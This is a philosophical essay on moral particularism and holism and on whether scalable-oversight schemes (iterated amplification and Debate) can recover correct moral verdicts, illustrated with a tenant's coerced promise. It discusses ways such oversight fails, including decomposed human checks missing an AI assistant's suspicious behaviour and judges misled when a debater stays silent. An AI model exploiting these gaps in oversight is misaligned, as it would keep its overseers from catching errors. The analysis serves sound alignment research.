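In *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, Lechler (2012) defends particularists by suggesting that they might use different rules in different contexts, each of them quasi-additive, with no finite statement of which rule applies where. Berker had anticipated this defence and gave as a counterexample a rule that adds r₁ and r₂ but subtracts 500 whenever r₁ is exactly 10. The rule looks like addition in both kinds of case, but a reason with weight +10 lowers the total by 490. Lechler replies that only peculiar rules have this defect. A particularist might add up the reasons in most contexts and count the reasons against an action twice in others, and this need not reverse the effect of any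 reason. She concedes that Dancy would probably want more variety than a small set of rules allows.

Her other replies question whether particularists need to know so much about the rule. Their view is compatible with the rule being quasi-additive. If reasons have pushed in their own direction in every case a person has considered, that is evidence that they generally do. And a person may be able to tell what a reason contributes in the present case without knowing what would happen in all the others.

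Dancy nevertheless denies that reasons always behave this way. He says that adding a second reason can weaken the case, and compares reasons to rats that fight among themselves. Lechler shows how this could be true with an example about live music in a bar. The musicians are bad, which is a reason not to go. They also play folk music, which the customer dislikes, and that is another reason not to go. But she minds bad playing less in folk music than in other styles. Suppose the bad playing counted −5, and learning about the folk music reduces this to −2 while adding −1 of its own. The total rises from −5 to −3, although the new fact is a reason against going. Lechler calls the −1 its direct contribution and the change to the other reason its indirect contribution. She thinks that talk of reasons is coherent as long as the direct contributions are negative for reasons against an action and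 positive for reasons in favour.

This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence. But it works by granting that reasons push in their own direction once the context has fixed them, which is much more order than the phrase "no finite rule" suggests. The answer also depends on a particular view of how people deliberate. Berker's framework implies that people determine every reason and its weight before weighing them. Lechler attributes to Dancy the view that people take in considerations gradually and may revise earlier weights as they go. Someone who scored the bad playing −5 and then left could not later revise the score to −2.

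### Whether moral knowledge needs a finite pattern

McKeever and Ridge argue that the list of exceptions to a principle must end. As Schroeder presents it, the argument begins with the fact that people often reach justified moral conclusions from a brief description of a situation. McKeever and Ridge think this would be impossible without some hedged principles, which hold other things being equal. They then consider a practically wise person, who can judge what is right in new circumstances if she has complete information about them. They argue that she could do this only if there were a limited number of possible reasons to check for and a limited number of conditions that could defeat those reasons. If so, a principle could in theory list them all and would no longer need a hedge.

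Väyrynen (2023) explains that someone who knows that a reason holds has to be sensitive to anything that might disable it, and to anything that might stop the disabler from working. For example, if the tenant learned that the penalty did not exist and then repeated her promise anyway, the earlier deception would presumably no longer matter. If there were infinitely many such factors, a person of limited ability could not judge reliably, yet particularists agree that people have some moral knowledge.

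Schroeder finds neither stage convincing. People constantly draw general conclusions from limited evidence, for instance about the colour of swans after seeing a hundred white ones. It is far from clear that these conclusions are justified only if a true hedged principle connects a hundred white swans with all swans. He also doubts that particularists must believe that some person can judge correctly in any new situation, since they can accept that people know many moral truths without believing this. He allows that McKeever and Ridge argue more convincingly when they appeal to people's moral judgements about fiction, where readers assess quite unfamiliar circumstances.

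His most damaging objection is that knowledge in general does not require a short list of possible defeaters. McKeever and Ridge allow that almost anything can be evidence for anything else and that almost anything can defeat that evidence, yet people still know things. They therefore need to explain why morality should be special. The encyclopedia reports two further replies. One is that the argument may rely on a very demanding standard, on which knowing something requires being able to rule out every possible defeater. The other is that practical wisdom may be a skill that covers a wide range of cases but fails in utterly novel ones.

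Schroeder describes Jackson, Pettit and Smith as holding that nobody is competent in moral thought without accepting certain basic principles. Väyrynen notes that this acceptance may be only implicit, and that the principles may be very hard to work out. Like the argument from practical wisdom, their argument about learning the word "right" would show at most that a finite pattern exists and that some people can follow it. But a manager who wanted to give workers a complete list of questions would need somebody to have written the pattern down.

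### Defaults, hedges and "that's it"

Even if the list never ends, general moral claims might still be useful in a weaker form. Particularists have their own motive for wanting these weaker claims. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, raise the concern that holism combined with particularism lets an enormous range of considerations be reasons. Even the colour of someone's shoelaces can be a reason if red laces are a signal to an accomplice. It would be odd if pain and promises had no deeper moral importance than shoelaces.

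Dancy responds that promises are default reasons, so we need an explanation only when they don't count. Shoelaces need one when they do count, because they matter only if something about the case makes them matter. Cullity's "presumptive reasons" also attempt to describe reasons that need not be decisive or count in every case.

Väyrynen (2023) points out that a default could be a fact about communication, about knowledge or about morality itself, and philosophers disagree about which of these notions is defensible. The difference could matter in practice, because a default about knowledge would let a worker presume that a promise counts until she hears otherwise, while a default about morality might not. If the manager sent her only disputed promises, most of which the agent had obtained by threats, promises would still morally count by default, but she would be unwise to presume that any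 particular one of these did.

A default also doesn't show how common the exceptions are. The encyclopedia describes work by Ravi Thakral that compares moral principles with sentences such as "mosquitoes have wings" and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus". People accept both sentences, although almost all mosquitoes have wings and few carry the virus.

A hedge can also make a principle empty. If "breaking promises is wrong, other things being equal" meant only "breaking promises is wrong, except when it isn't", it would explain nothing. Mark Lance and Margaret Little try to avoid this by restricting moral generalizations to privileged or normal conditions. Lying is wrong under such conditions, but they may not hold if, for example, a murderer at the door asks where his victim is, or the lie is part of a game in which deception is the fun. In the game, the rule against lying no longer has a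 point, so there is no wrongness to outweigh.

Richard Holton suggests, more narrowly, that a moral principle contains a hidden clause, "and that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes it given the facts of the case. In the tenant case, one principle might be that if the tenant promised to leave by Friday, and that's it, the manager may hold her to the date. Another might be that if she promised because of a false threat, and that's it, the manager may not. The deceived tenant fits both descriptions, but the second principle supersedes the first, so only the second yields a verdict. On Holton's view, every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all.

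A worker who has heard only about the promise can state Holton's first principle, but she can't assert "that's it", because this is a claim about everything else in the case. Somebody who has seen the whole case has to make that claim.

Default logic offers a more formal treatment. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. In a default logic, a new premise can remove a conclusion, and a further premise can bring it back. Schroeder credits Jeff Horty with showing in detail how such a logic can represent reasons as defaults that nothing has defeated, along with enablers, disablers, intensifiers and attenuators. A toy system with three rules is enough to show the idea:

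* Rule 1: if the tenant promised, conclude that the manager should hold her to the date.
* Rule 2: if she promised because of a false threat, set Rule 1 aside.
* Rule 3: if she repeated the promise after learning the truth, set Rule 2 aside.

The conclusion then depends on the facts as follows:

| Facts | Rules that apply | Rule set aside | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| She promised | 1 | None | Hold her to the date |
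| She promised because of a false threat | 1 and 2 | 1 | None |
| She promised because of a false threat, then repeated the promise knowing the truth | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | Hold her to the date |

In the last row, Rule 3 removes Rule 2, so nothing removes Rule 1 and the original conclusion returns. In the middle row, the promise no longer counts as a reason and the system reaches no conclusion, so the decision depends on any other reasons the manager has. To make the promise count against enforcement, as in the formula 3P − 4PD, someone would have to add a rule with the opposite conclusion.

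Schroeder thinks a model like Horty's explains why reasons seem so sensitive to context. In Ross's theory, a verdict about whether an act is wrong summarises all the prima facie duties in the case. Claims about reasons may be similar summaries at a lower level, each depending on all the defaults in play. General rules would then produce this sensitivity.

The table also shows why the manager needs the facts behind a worker's conclusion. If a worker knows only about the tenant's promise, the worker reasons correctly in concluding that the manager should hold the tenant to the date. But the manager can't just combine this conclusion with a report about the threat. She has to go back to the facts and apply the rules again. A default conclusion is useful mainly as something for others to challenge, which is close to how Debate uses it.

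### How much division each position allows

Codified holism allows a moral judgement to be divided among workers the most, as long as the rule is short and complete. One worker can find out whether the tenant promised and another whether the agent threatened her, without either knowing the rest of the case. The rule then determines the moral verdict from their findings. Whole reasons allow the same division if they consist of neutral facts. Horty's approach allows almost as much, but its conclusions remain open to revision if some of the rules are missing.

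If a finite pattern exists but nobody has written it down, as the views of McKeever and Ridge and of Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow, workers can still collect the facts, but a competent judge must decide which facts to ask for and what overall judgement they support. Whole reasons that contain words like "dishonest" or "innocuous" belong at about this level too, because a worker has to see much of the case to apply such a word.

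Holton, and Lance and Little, allow less decomposition. Their principles give a provisional answer about a promise or a lie, but someone has to look at the whole case to confirm that no other principle takes over or that conditions are normal. On Lechler's interpretation, Dancy's view requires one person to follow the case from beginning to end. That person can take up considerations one at a time, but must be free to revise earlier judgements.

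The position Berker attributes to particularists allows the least decomposition. Workers could still report whether the agent had made a threat. But if they reported that the promise counted in favour of enforcement, the manager could not tell whether this made enforcement more or less right.

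## Iterated amplification: answering value sub-questions apart from the case

In iterated amplification, each worker answers part of a question, so anyone who thinks that how a moral consideration counts depends on the whole case has an obvious objection. A limited search found no author who had published the objection as a numbered argument. The version below is a reconstruction that combines holism with the method Christiano and colleagues describe.

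1. In iterated amplification, workers answer questions about what single considerations count for, and they answer without the rest of the case.
2. What a consideration counts for can depend on the rest of the case.
3. So a worker may lack a fact that determines the right answer, and can then report only what the consideration usually counts for.
4. Whoever combines the reports cannot correct this, because the reports leave out the missing fact and the combining rule takes no account of it.
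5. So the combined verdict can be wrong even if every worker answers as well as possible.
6. The AI system learns from the combined verdicts, and no outside standard corrects them.
7. So the system can learn wrong moral verdicts from workers who all answered well.

Steps 3, 5 and 7 are meant to follow from the others, so a critic has to reject step 1, 2, 4 or 6.

| Step | Who can reject it | Why |
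|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defenders of amplification | Workers can receive as much of the case as they need |
| 2 | Atomists, such as Crisp and Raz | A fully described reason counts the same way everywhere |
| 4 | Generalists who accept holism, such as McKeever and Ridge | A rule can mention the fact that changes the reason |
| 4 | Defenders who let a person combine the answers | That person can ask for more facts before deciding |

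Nobody in the table rejects step 6, and Christiano and colleagues themselves say they have no external measure of a good answer. If a case is short enough to read in full, a supervisor could still check the verdict against the opinions of people who have read all of it.

Rejecting step 2 helps atomists less than one might expect, because a worker who hears only about the promise still has only part of what atomists would call the reason.

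The closest published arguments apply holism to other parts of AI design. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why people need to keep revising their instructions to autonomous AI agents. *Morality first?* (Sharadin, 2024) uses it to criticise training AI systems on moral values before other values.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the AI system in training and Amplifyᴴ(X) for the person working with several copies of the system. Four processes run at the same time:

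1. A program draws a question Q from a prepared set. The person asks a sub-question Q₁ and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, k, and then the person writes an answer A to the original question. The program saves the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. Another model, H′, learns from the transcripts to imitate the person, both in choosing sub-questions and in writing final answers.
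3. H′ takes the person's place and works with X on many more questions. Each one produces a pair (Q, A).
4. X learns from these pairs to give A directly when it receives Q.

The person can choose each sub-question in light of the earlier answers. H′ is meant to save the person's time. In the experiments, H′ needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of decomposition per task, while a system that learned directly from correct answers needed tens of millions of them.

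Christiano and colleagues hope that X will pick up the person's values from how she combines the sub-answers, while it learns to do the task.

### The tenant case in the loop

Suppose the question is "Should the manager hold this tenant to her promise to leave by Friday?" The answer depends on a long file of leases and emails, which the person doesn't have time to read. She asks three sub-questions:

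* Did the tenant promise to leave by Friday? Yes.
* Does her promise count in favour of holding her to the date? Yes, strongly.
* Would anyone lose out if she stayed longer? Yes, another renter is waiting.

The person answers that the manager should hold the tenant to the date. H′ then learns to ask similar questions about similar cases, and X learns to give this verdict directly. In a later round, somebody asks which of forty departing tenants the company should hold to their dates. The person overseeing that round asks X about each tenant and combines X's answers into a larger one. The mistake is now two levels below that larger answer, and nobody has any particular reason to look for it.

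If the person had asked "Why did she promise?" instead, X's answer might have mentioned the penalty. The person could then have asked whether the lease contained one, learned that it did not, and given the opposite answer. The same loop would have trained H′ to generate questions about how people came to make their promises. So the loop can handle a reason that depends on context, as long as somebody asks the right question.

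Step 1 also describes the experiments poorly, because in them the coordinator lacks the context. X processes all the facts in a problem and uses them for every sub-question, whereas H and H′ never see all of them. If a property company built its system this way, the copy of X that answered the question about the promise would have access to the agent's emails.

This weakens the objection but does not remove it. X learns to use the file from answers the coordinator has assembled, so if the coordinator never connects threats with promises, those answers give X no reason to connect them. A present-day language model might still mention the threat unprompted, because it would start with much moral knowledge from earlier training. Christiano and colleagues also hope that the coordinator can keep splitting a question until each piece depends only on isolated facts. "Does the lease contain a penalty?"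 is already such a question, but holism gives a reason to doubt that "Does her promise count?" ever becomes one.

The experiments covered five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One problem is to total a function over all strings that match a pattern such as 0??1??, where each question mark can be 0 or 1. The program replaces the first question mark with 0 and then with 1, requests the total in each case, and adds the two totals. This works because each string contributes the same amount whatever else is in the sum.

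Another problem defines variables by statements such as x = f(y, z), where f is an arbitrary table with 64 entries. Changing y from 3 to 4 might raise x when z is 1 and lower it when z is 2, so y doesn't make a fixed contribution to x the way it would in addition. The program works out y and z, then looks up the entry for that pair. Amplification learned both problems almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers did.

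So amplification can cope with a very strong form of context-dependence. But in the table problem, the definition of x lists the variables that matter, and the table gives the result for every combination of them. A property manager has no such list or table. The toy problems are therefore much closer to codified holism than to Dancy's view. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments give no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

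### Leaving out the fact that matters

A sub-question can get a wrong answer because whoever wrote it left out a fact that determines the answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, in which an AI system divided tasks into parts and passed some of them to people. This helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The sub-tasks drew attention to what a conversation was about, when the task was to judge whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. It would be a similar mistake to ask what the tenant promised but never how the agent got her to promise it.

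The natural reply is to send more context. Shi and colleagues tried this in their own version of the method, in which the AI system explains why each sub-task is relevant and identifies the supporting context. Committees of three people answered 64.5% of questions correctly with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions the AI system got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% without the help to 21.8% with it.

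These results are hard to apply to the tenant case. Shi and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't establish what effect the assistance had. On one set of questions, the AI system had also filled in answers to 96% of the sub-tasks, so people mostly reviewed its work. Still, the drop in accuracy suggests that people who rely on an AI system to prepare the sub-tasks may adopt its mistakes.

For a small case, the manager can send every worker the whole file. Step 1 is then false and the objection fails, but dividing the question saves less effort because each worker has to read everything. For a case too large to send whole, somebody has to choose what to include, and that choice is partly a moral judgement. An email in which the agent mentions a penalty looks like routine paperwork to someone who has not wondered whether the tenant promised freely. The wording also matters, because "She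 promised after the agent explained the penalty" and "She promised because the agent invented a penalty" could describe the same email, and a worker would probably answer differently after reading each.

The manager could ask another worker which facts bear on the promise, but that worker would also need to know what is in the file, so the same problem arises again. This may not be serious in practice, because recognising that a fact might matter is often easier than deciding how much it matters. Sending an irrelevant email wastes only a few minutes of a worker's time, but leaving out a relevant one can reverse the verdict, so a cautious manager would send anything that looked even slightly relevant. That manager would go wrong mainly when the important fact looked entirely ordinary.

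### Answers that come back as fixed weights

Even if a worker eventually discovers the threat, it may be too late to affect an earlier answer. Suppose one worker reports that the promise counts +3 in favour of holding the tenant to the date, and another reports that the difficulty of moving this week counts −2. The total is +1, so the manager should hold her to it. A third worker then discovers the threat. If the threat disables the promise, the +3 should become 0 and the total should become −2. But the manager has already recorded the +3, and it will stay there unless somebody changes it.

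*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), a proposal for AI systems that deliberate from several ethical perspectives, raises this problem for moral deliberation in general. Deliberation often brings up considerations that change how people understand the situation, so the weights they first assigned no longer apply.

The trouble here comes from fixing the weights early, and holism is no reason to avoid weights altogether. Tucker (2022) argues in *A Holist Balance Scale* that the familiar picture of weighing reasons on a scale can allow for weights that depend on context. On a view like his, the manager can still add up the weights, as long as she waits to assign them until she knows the relevant facts.

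A worker could also give a conditional answer, such as "+3 if she promised freely, and 0 if somebody deceived her". A complete answer covering the twenty features considered earlier would be too long to write out, but the worker doesn't need to. If the worker can ask the manager about one feature at a time, she can find the right entry for this tenant in at most twenty questions, and usually far fewer.

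This does require the worker to know which twenty features to ask about. Baum and colleagues discuss a research-group leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. By default, the agent may decline unsolicited media requests. This default no longer holds when a long-standing collaborator writes to her as a journalist. The paper claims that no fuller statement of the default could have prevented this. That seems too strong, since adding "unless the journalist is a collaborator" would have covered this case. But the group leader probably would not have thought of this exception until the request arrived.

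### Choosing the rule before seeing the case

A third way to go wrong is to decide how to combine the answers before knowing anything about the case. The manager might tell her workers to score every tenant on the same five considerations and then add up the scores. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods for improving language models' answers, notes that a structure people design in advance is efficient, gives less variable results, and can include checks for known weaknesses. But a fixed structure is hard to adapt to a particular input. The survey suggests letting language models help with the decomposition, which makes the structure more flexible but gives them more influence over what counts as relevant.

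The weak Pareto principle requires only that if every moral theory under consideration ranks one action above another, the overall verdict does too. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, show that even this minimal combining rule can fail once an AI agent takes account of contextual factors, such as how well it can predict the effects of its actions. They regard the failure as a variation of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

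Some invented numbers show how such a reversal can arise. Two moral theories score the manager's options out of ten, and both prefer holding the tenant to the date:

| | Theory based on consequences | Theory based on duties |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hold her to the date | 9 | 3 |
| Let her stay | 8 | 2 |

Suppose the effects of making her leave are hard to predict, so the consequence-based theory gets a weight of 0.2 for that option and the duty-based theory gets 0.8. The effects of letting her stay are easy to predict, so the weights for that option are reversed. Making her leave then scores 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2, and letting her stay scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. Letting her stay has the higher score, even though both theories rank it lower.

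This could be a reason not to use different weights for the two options, since weak Pareto seems more secure than any particular way of handling uncertainty. Szabo and Modgil instead conclude that aggregation methods that ignore context are limited. Either way, a manager who adopted weak Pareto in advance and collected only the two rankings would never learn that the context raised a question about it.

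### Leaving the final judgement to a person

Amplification needs no fixed rule for combining answers, because the person who asked the sub-questions can combine them however she likes. Her judgement has much the same role as in pluralist theories like Ross's, where Berker says judgement has an "ineliminable role" in deciding what to do. When she hears about the threat, she can ignore the earlier report about the promise, ask about the promise again with more context, or change her mind about the whole case.

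But this judgement may be the hard part of the question, and nobody has decomposed it. The workers have gathered facts and perhaps offered opinions, but one person still has to reach an overall judgement from them.

Christiano and colleagues have a good but limited answer to this. The sub-answers only need to help a little, so the decomposition need not be efficient or even capture the whole problem. If ten copies of X and a person do 10% better together than one copy does alone, their joint answers are still worth learning from. A manager who knows about the threat will probably judge the tenant's case better than one who doesn't, even if she makes the moral judgement alone, and this is consistent with holism.

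This defence works better for the tenant case, which a well-informed person can judge with little difficulty, than for large problems like the transit design. Suppose the workers return thousands of findings about routes, groups of users, construction and social consequences, and the force of each depends on many of the others. The person at the top can read only a summary. If she has to see how the findings bear on one another to judge them, better workers can help her only up to a point.

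She could ask X to help her combine the findings, as Christiano and colleagues expect will eventually happen. But X learned how to combine considerations by learning from her earlier judgements, or those of H′, on smaller questions. Whether that skill carries over to larger moral questions is an empirical matter. Holism makes it less certain that it will, since considerations left out of a small question might change how the others count.

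H′ also complicates the reply. The person may weigh each case freely, but X learns mostly from H′, which imitates her. If her judgements follow a pattern that H′ can learn from thousands of examples, the imitation may be good enough. Otherwise, H′ will probably reproduce her typical judgements and miss her exceptions, which matter most to the particularist.

One response is to give up decomposition for such tasks. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a method for tasks that are "not easily decomposable". Specialists in different fields supply complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer without identifying the right one. A housing lawyer, for example, might know that one proposed treatment of the tenant is unacceptable without knowing which treatment is best. This method divides the expertise without dividing the task. But in a moral case, the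 lawyer may need to know about the threat even to rule out a treatment.

### Whether long reflection is also a series of small steps

Defenders of factored cognition can also point out that people solve hard problems in small steps. Someone who multiplies two large numbers in her head does a series of smaller multiplications. Someone who spends a weekend thinking about the tenant asks herself what the tenant said, why she said it and who else the decision affects, and each answer leads to another question. If careful moral reflection already consists of small steps, amplification can't be faulted merely for using them too.

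This is right about the steps, but amplification also separates them from one another. When the manager remembers the agent's email on Saturday, her view of the promise changes at once, without her having to go back to Friday's conclusion. In amplification, a worker's sub-answer stays the same until somebody decides to ask again. Much of what the worker noticed also never reaches the coordinator. A person who reads the tenant's messages may sense that she was frightened, but a worker who reads them may report only that she agreed to leave.

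The number of steps matters as well. Suppose that understanding a problem helps a person to ask better questions, so that each answer increases her understanding by a fraction c. After t answers, her understanding has grown by a factor of

(1 + c)ᵗ

If c is 0.1, ten answers multiply it by about 2.6 and a hundred multiply it by nearly 14,000. No real problem follows the formula exactly, but it shows why limiting the number of questions, as amplification does, can be a serious disadvantage. The coordinator can pass sub-questions to other workers, who may ask further questions, but those workers start without the understanding she has built up.

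Small steps might still add up to seeing a case as a whole. Baum and colleagues give an example in which the group leader's agent declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. Over a week, most of the meetings it declines are with students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern, but she might approve each refusal on its own. Somebody who checked the refusals one by one would miss the problem. But "Do the people we turned away have anything in common?" is a factual question that one worker could answer from the list of refusals.

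So some of what people call seeing the whole is asking how the parts relate, which amplification allows. But it can't guarantee that anyone will think to ask. The group leader would probably ask about students because she cares about mentoring and the refusals make her uneasy. If McDowell is right that noticing such things depends on a person's character, a worker's character has little chance to help her when she sees only one refusal at a time.

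Reflective equilibrium is a method in which people go back and forth between general principles and judgements about cases, revising both. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends adapting this method for AI and supports Debate partly because it allows this kind of deliberation. Amplification also allows it, but only if the coordinator can reopen earlier sub-questions and has enough rounds left to do so.

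### Splitting value by domain

Sharadin is concerned with a different division. Most attempts to build AI systems that respond to human values start with moral values and leave others, such as humour, good taste and self-interest, for later. He calls this strategy Morality First and argues that it depends on three doubtful assumptions:

* Importance: morality matters more than other kinds of value.
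* Transfer: methods that make a system sensitive to moral values will also work for other values.
* Relation: different kinds of value usually interact by outweighing one another.

Sharadin argues against Importance by imagining an action that is slightly disrespectful to somebody but enormously improves the agent's own life. It's far from obvious that the moral consideration outweighs the benefit. He argues against Transfer by suggesting that different values may require different abilities. For example, a written description might be enough for judging whether an action is unfair, but perhaps nobody can appreciate how good a piece of chocolate tastes without eating it. He admits that this is a guess made without empirical evidence, and he invites others to provide some.

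Relation is the assumption closest to the tenant case. Sharadin argues that values not only outweigh one another but also strengthen, weaken and disable one another. A joke may be funnier because its target is a terrible person, and less funny because its target is someone everybody loves. If values only outweighed one another, a developer could teach a system about each kind separately and later teach it how to compare them. On Sharadin's view, a system that learned about one kind of value in isolation would learn a distorted version even of that kind, and standard benchmarks are badly suited to detecting the distortion. He claims only that this kind of holism is a serious possibility, and that developers who ignore it risk an upper limit on how well their systems can do.

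However, splitting value by domain need not hide any facts from the person judging, which weakens the charge of distortion. Suppose people read complete jokes and label them cruel or not cruel. They know who the target is and how funny the joke is, and their labels can reflect both. A system trained on these labels might learn how humour affects cruelty, even if nobody asked it what is funny. It would still not know whether to tell the joke, because that also depends on how much the humour is worth. The charge is more convincing when the examples leave out the other values, or when people are instructed to disregard them.

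Sharadin proposes instead to teach a system about all kinds of value at once, which he concedes would be far more difficult. He also mentions a compromise in which developers group together the domains that interact most, such as morality and self-interest. A coordinator in iterated amplification could do the same within a single case. She could give one worker the promise and everything about how the agent obtained it, and give another the cost of repainting the flat. She would need some idea of which considerations interact before she divided them up. A rough idea might be enough, and she could get it from similar cases that people had already judged whole.

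## Debate: settling a moral question through one disputed point

In iterated amplification, the false threat emerges only if the coordinator thinks to ask why the tenant made her promise. In Debate, an AI system can win by bringing the threat up. The judge doesn't have to think of every question that might matter, but she must recognise an important fact when a debater mentions it.

### How the game works

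In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues describe, one AI system's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistake pass. The systems choose their own answers, which may be the same, so neither has to defend something false. Users of the trained system can stop after the opening answers, because a system that expects a capable opponent should open with an answer it can defend.

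If the traveller in the holiday example could always say which of two destinations she prefers, two opening answers would be enough. If Alice named anything but the best destination, Bob could name a better one and win. Further statements are necessary because the traveller's preference may rest on a mistake. She leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, and then the passport problem and the expedited service each change her mind. She may feel certain at each stage, so her certainty can't be the signal to stop. The debate ends when one of the systems resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects would change her mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska.

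### Why one line of argument might be enough

The debate the traveller hears is almost entirely about passports, but the same question could have produced many others. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) shows part of the tree of possible debates. In one branch, the system arguing for Alaska says that Bali is too hot, and its opponent replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Other branches cover jet lag, the cost of the trip and a business call at an awkward hour. With only ten possible remarks at each of six turns, there would be a million possible debates.

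The traveller can learn something about other possible debates from a single one, because strong opponents choose which points to dispute. If Alice is good at predicting which objections will succeed, she raises the most promising one. When the passport objection fails, the complaints about heat and jet lag would probably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves in Go can still guess which of two players is stronger by seeing who wins one game.

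In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving compares debate with amplification. In amplification, a coordinator who wants to trust an answer has to trust every sub-answer beneath it. In debate, a debater points to the sub-answer most likely to be false, and the argument continues only there. If strong debaters follow the most suspicious path and find nothing wrong, the other sub-answers are probably sound.

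Irving and colleagues treat the whole tree as the reason for the answer and the path as only evidence about the tree. Debate therefore doesn't assume that the passport matters in isolation or that each remark has a fixed weight. It is compatible with the holist view that the force of the passport objection depends on everything else about the trip, as long as the debaters take this into account when they choose what to say.

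One possible remark in the 2019 tree is "There are no larger considerations", which is a claim about all the considerations nobody has mentioned. The traveller can't look this up, but she can see whether the opponent names a larger one.

### What counts as the right answer

Debate about a question of values needs a definition of what a successful debate would find out. Irving and Askell assume that human values are too complex to describe with simple rules, partly because values depend on many facts about the world. Developers therefore can't cleanly separate values from facts when they build a model. For example, a rule that mentions gender works only if the system recognises gender accurately. Irving and Askell cite a study by Buolamwini and Gebru in which several commercial classifiers with an error rate of 1% on white men failed to recognise black women up to 34% of the time.

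This claim is weaker than McDowell's idea that cruel acts may have no neutral feature in common, since a better classifier would solve the problem in the example. But it still makes it harder to limit a debate to facts and leave the values for later. Whether the agent's email was a threat is less plainly a question of fact than whether it mentioned a penalty, particularly if the agent wrote politely.

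Irving and Askell hope to approximate the answer a person would give if she had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in recognising and avoiding her biases. They call this reflective equilibrium. This is why they would sometimes ask a person whether she prefers A to B in light of a particular argument, instead of simply asking which she prefers. The definition does not require her to end up with moral principles, so a particularist could accept it as a target. Irving and Askell are unsure that the idea is well defined for real people, whose judgements may never form a consistent system. They are somewhat reassured that a debate can still persuade a judge who relies on intuition and emotion.

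### The tenant case as a debate

Suppose Alice and Bob have read the whole file on the tenant, but the manager, who acts as judge, has not. Alice says the manager should hold the tenant to Friday because the tenant promised. Bob says the manager should not, because the tenant promised under a false threat.

Alice now has to answer the point about the threat. She could claim that the penalty was real, but Bob would ask to see the clause, and the lease doesn't contain one. She could also claim that the tenant repeated her promise after learning the truth, but she would have to quote the message, and there isn't one. Alice has no other replies about the promise, and Bob closes by saying that nothing else in the file makes it binding.

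This is probably the best answer that defenders of Debate can give to a particularist. The manager began with a default reason instead of scoring the promise at +3, scoring the deception separately and adding the two. Bob then had an incentive to look for anything that might defeat that reason. Neither side had to list every possible exception, because Bob needed only the one that applied to this tenant.

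In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving makes a similar point about job applications. People who assess a candidate by amplification might break the question down carefully and never think to ask whether the name on the résumé is influencing them. In a debate, one of the systems could point this out. Irving and Askell propose a similar experiment, based on a study in which employers received about 5,000 résumés and responded differently depending on whether a name sounded white or African American. An argument that explicitly relied on the name might strike many judges as racist, and some might then correct themselves.

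But showing that the promise has no force does not settle what the manager should do. Suppose Alice now says that another renter is waiting for the flat. Irving and colleagues write that a debater who switches arguments admits defeat. This makes sense when Alice swaps Alaska for Hawaii, because the answer itself has changed. The waiting renter, however, is another reason for the same answer and may be a good one, yet a manager who applied the rule strictly would ignore it.

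Alice could avoid this trap by opening with a fuller claim, for example that the renter's need would justify holding the tenant to the date even without the promise. Bob would then have to attack that claim, and the debate might never mention the threat. So a debate can show efficiently that one reason fails, but only if the opening makes clear how the verdict depends on that reason.

### "Nothing else matters here"

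Bob's closing remark resembles Holton's clause "and that's it". Bob can assert that clause because he has read the whole file, unlike a worker who has seen only the promise. The manager has not read the file, but she can treat Alice's silence as evidence that no fact makes the promise binding after all, since Alice would have won by naming one.

How good this evidence is depends on how likely Alice would be to find such a fact. Let p be the chance, before the debate, that the file contains a further fact that would reverse the verdict. Let f be the chance that Alice would find and mention it if it were there. After Alice says nothing, the chance that such a fact exists is

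p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

If p is 0.3 and f is 0.9, Alice's silence lowers the chance from 30% to about 4%. If f is 0.5, the chance falls only to about 18%. If Alice would never find the fact, the manager learns nothing from her silence.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving illustrates the problem with a debate about whether there are any black swans, in a world that contains exactly one. A debater who says there are none should lose, because the opponent can simply point to the black swan. But a weak opponent may not find it and so leave the false claim unrefuted. Short debates can therefore replace long investigations only if the debaters are strong enough to find the decisive evidence.

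Alice wants to win, so even after finding a relevant fact, Alice will mention it only if it seems likely to sway the manager. Alice's silence is therefore evidence only that nothing else in the file would change this manager's mind. Holton's clause is that no other principle changes the verdict. The two claims are equivalent only if the manager would respond to every consideration that matters, and much of the particularist's remaining case depends on whether she would.

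### Features that matter only together

The threat is an easy case for Debate because one fact defeats the promise. Suppose instead that the agent never mentioned a penalty but did ten things over three weeks, such as phoning on two Sundays, remarking that references can take a long time, and asking whether the tenant's sister still lived nearby. None of them would matter much alone, but together they frightened the tenant into promising.

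Bob says that the agent intimidated the tenant. Alice picks one incident and replies, correctly, that a phone call on a Sunday is not intimidating. Irving and colleagues want judges to award a win for one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent gave several arguments, because otherwise a short debate could not represent a large tree of possible arguments. They admit that judges may find this unnatural. Here the rule would give the wrong result, because Alice could correctly say the same about each incident even if together they amounted to intimidation.

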